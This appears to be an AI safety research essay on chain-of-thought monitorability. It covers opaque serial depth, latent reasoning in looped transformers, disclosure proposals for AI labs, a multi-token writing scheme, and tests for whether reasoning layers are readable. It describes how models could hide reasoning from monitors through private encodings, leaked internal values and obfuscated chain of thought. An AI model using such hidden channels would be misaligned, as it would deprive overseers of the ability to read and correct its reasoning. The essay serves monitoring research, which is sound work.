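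Internal vectors can hold information that is missing from the text, as Ferreira and colleagues found with hints and Torrielli and colleagues found with secret words. Both results show that someone who reads every token can still miss information that later positions receive, though neither shows long hidden reasoning.

Some designs would also remove the limit on length. A looped transformer runs the same layers several times before it writes a token, which multiplies the depth by the number of loops. If the early loops at one position could also use vectors from the late loops at the previous position, a chain of computation could return to the early loops at every token without passing through the text. Sheffield and colleagues point out that the depth would then grow in proportion to the number of tokens, even though the model kept writing words.

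Depth also doesn't measure how much computation happens in parallel. A group of deep latent-reasoning models that exchange internal vectors may be only slightly deeper than one such model, but can do far more computation that can't be read. Redwood Research suggests also tracking the most computation a system can do without passing through readable text.

### Asking companies to disclose depth

Depth became a public issue when reports about Astra's architecture appeared. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* collects two objections to relying on OpenAI's statement that Astra's depth was within a factor of two of GPT-4's, which had reassured many people. Ryan Greenblatt, a co-author of Sheffield's paper, pointed out that the number of loops might be a setting that OpenAI has kept low for now and could easily increase. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, had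 asked experts in circuit complexity about such limits, and they agreed that a limit on depth is useful only if it is very low.

One figure in the same post supports Irving. In a study of open models, those with 1.3 times as many layers could do tasks twice as long without written reasoning. The researchers weren't very confident in the exact number, and repeating layers may help less than adding new ones. But if the figure is roughly right, a factor of two in depth isn't negligible.

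Under Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), AI companies would do three things:

- They would report the range of opaque serial depths across their most capable general-purpose models, including internal prototypes. Outside evaluators could verify the figures by interviewing staff and giving them a way to report false claims, without seeing the architecture itself.
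- They would regularly share evidence about how easy these models are to monitor. Outside experts would see the unredacted results and run their own tests, such as training a model to complete a hidden task without alerting a monitor that reads its reasoning.
- They would publish a policy on which designs they consider risky, what evidence would show that such a design is safe to monitor, and how much performance they would give up to keep reasoning readable.

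The first item covers every model at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. Prototypes matter because a company can abandon a design more cheaply before building products on it.

The proposal would also have companies publish how they calculate depth. That should include which layers they counted as readable, since this choice can change the result a thousandfold. To address Greenblatt's objection, companies would also need to report the greatest depth at which a model still works well, not just the setting in use. Sheffield and colleagues mention this figure as useful but give priority to the greatest depth used in practice.

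Opaque serial depth isn't enough on its own, because a model can learn to do more within the same number of steps. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, OpenAI researchers including Pachocki (2026) found that models whose initial training made them better at predicting text were also better at reasoning without writing it down. Some architectural changes also improved this ability. Redwood Research therefore suggests that companies also measure what their models can do without written reasoning, and check whether a new design improves this more than it improves overall ability. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) asks all leading labs to publish how the ability to reason without writing changes with prediction error, as OpenAI has done.

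A related proposal, *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, lists four indicators of how natural and faithful a model's written reasoning is and how much it helps monitors. An audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind found that no company disclosed all four. The *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the industry's Frontier Model Forum, recommends that, all else equal, developers prefer architectures that need written reasoning for long chains of thought until other methods offer similar insight.

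### Writing many words at once

One argument for latent reasoning is that a token carries only about 17 bits, so a model discards most of what it has just computed. A proposal on an AI safety forum would let the model pass on more information without using hidden vectors, by having it write many English tokens in each pass instead of one while it reasons. For the final answer, the model would keep only the first token from each pass, so that it used more computation for each word.

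The proposer doesn't know how to make a model write many good tokens at once, but suggests one possible method. A small model would read the main model's internal vectors and write the next five tokens, and reinforcement learning would train the two models together.

Compared with feeding back vectors, the proposal does well on two of the three routes past the labels:

- Graded values would not pass through the text, because each position would hold one whole token. The small model would receive graded values from the main one, but only its chosen tokens would go into the text.
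- Off-vocabulary directions would not pass through the text either, for the same reason. Later positions could still attend to earlier internal vectors, as in any transformer.
- Private conventions would have more room. Six tokens can hold up to about 102 bits, and 100 tokens can hold about 1,700. If the model earned rewards only for correct answers, nothing would require it to use all those words with their ordinary meanings.

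Joint training is a particular concern in the suggested method because the main model could learn to send the small model instructions that produce useful but oddly chosen words. Freezing the small model after it had learned to write ordinary text would reduce this risk, though it might also reduce performance.

A wider channel may not be worse. Sheffield and colleagues mention the opposite argument, that a narrow channel could encourage hidden codes because the model has to fit more into each word, and they don't know which effect is stronger. They think writing a sentence per pass would probably be fine and writing 10,000 tokens per pass would be concerning, but their main definition sets no limit. If the model still treated the words as ordinary text, the proposal could therefore make the model's reasoning harder to follow without changing its opaque serial depth under that definition.

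### Tests for a readable layer

A designer who wants a layer to restart the count might first have to show that later computation uses only what people can read in that layer. The experiments in earlier sections suggest five requirements.

1. Swap soft values for hard ones. Replace each score with yes or no, or each mixture with its top token, and compare the answers case by case. The soft-trained models of Butt and colleagues kept their average accuracy after this swap, but an average can hide changes in individual answers. If the answers do change, the designer can keep the hard version or show readers the full values.

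2. Overwrite values. An edit that changes the label should change the answer as the label implies, and an edit that leaves the label unchanged should have no effect. Both halves are necessary, because concept models can respond well to corrections while still using leaked information.

3. Shuffle the labels and retrain. If a concept model still predicts the answer when its training labels come from other examples, the layer must be carrying something else. Park's hard model fell to chance on this test. For a language model, a rough equivalent would be to train it with reasoning text from unrelated problems. The right comparison would then be its accuracy with no reasoning at all, since it may know some answers already. This test shows what a design can leak under a given kind of training, so it can't clear a particular finished model.

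4. Rewrite text with the same meaning. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend replacing the model's reasoning with a paraphrase and checking whether performance falls. Unfamiliar wording can hurt a model for harmless reasons, so they describe a version that first trains the model briefly on both original and paraphrased reasoning. Redwood Research suggests a stronger rewriter that also replaces details with no clear source, such as an unexplained 20-digit number. A code in the claims themselves could survive any faithful paraphrase, so this test needs the second one beside it, with edits that change one claim at a time.

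5. Repeat all of these after further training. Anwar and colleagues showed that training can make written reasoning either harder or easier to monitor, so an old result may no longer apply. Retesting is necessary even if developers never reward or penalise the reasoning directly. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* describes how a model trained to produce safe-looking answers can also learn to write safe-looking reasoning. Developers should keep some versions of the tests out of training, because a model trained to pass a paraphrase or overwriting test may learn to pass it without becoming more readable.
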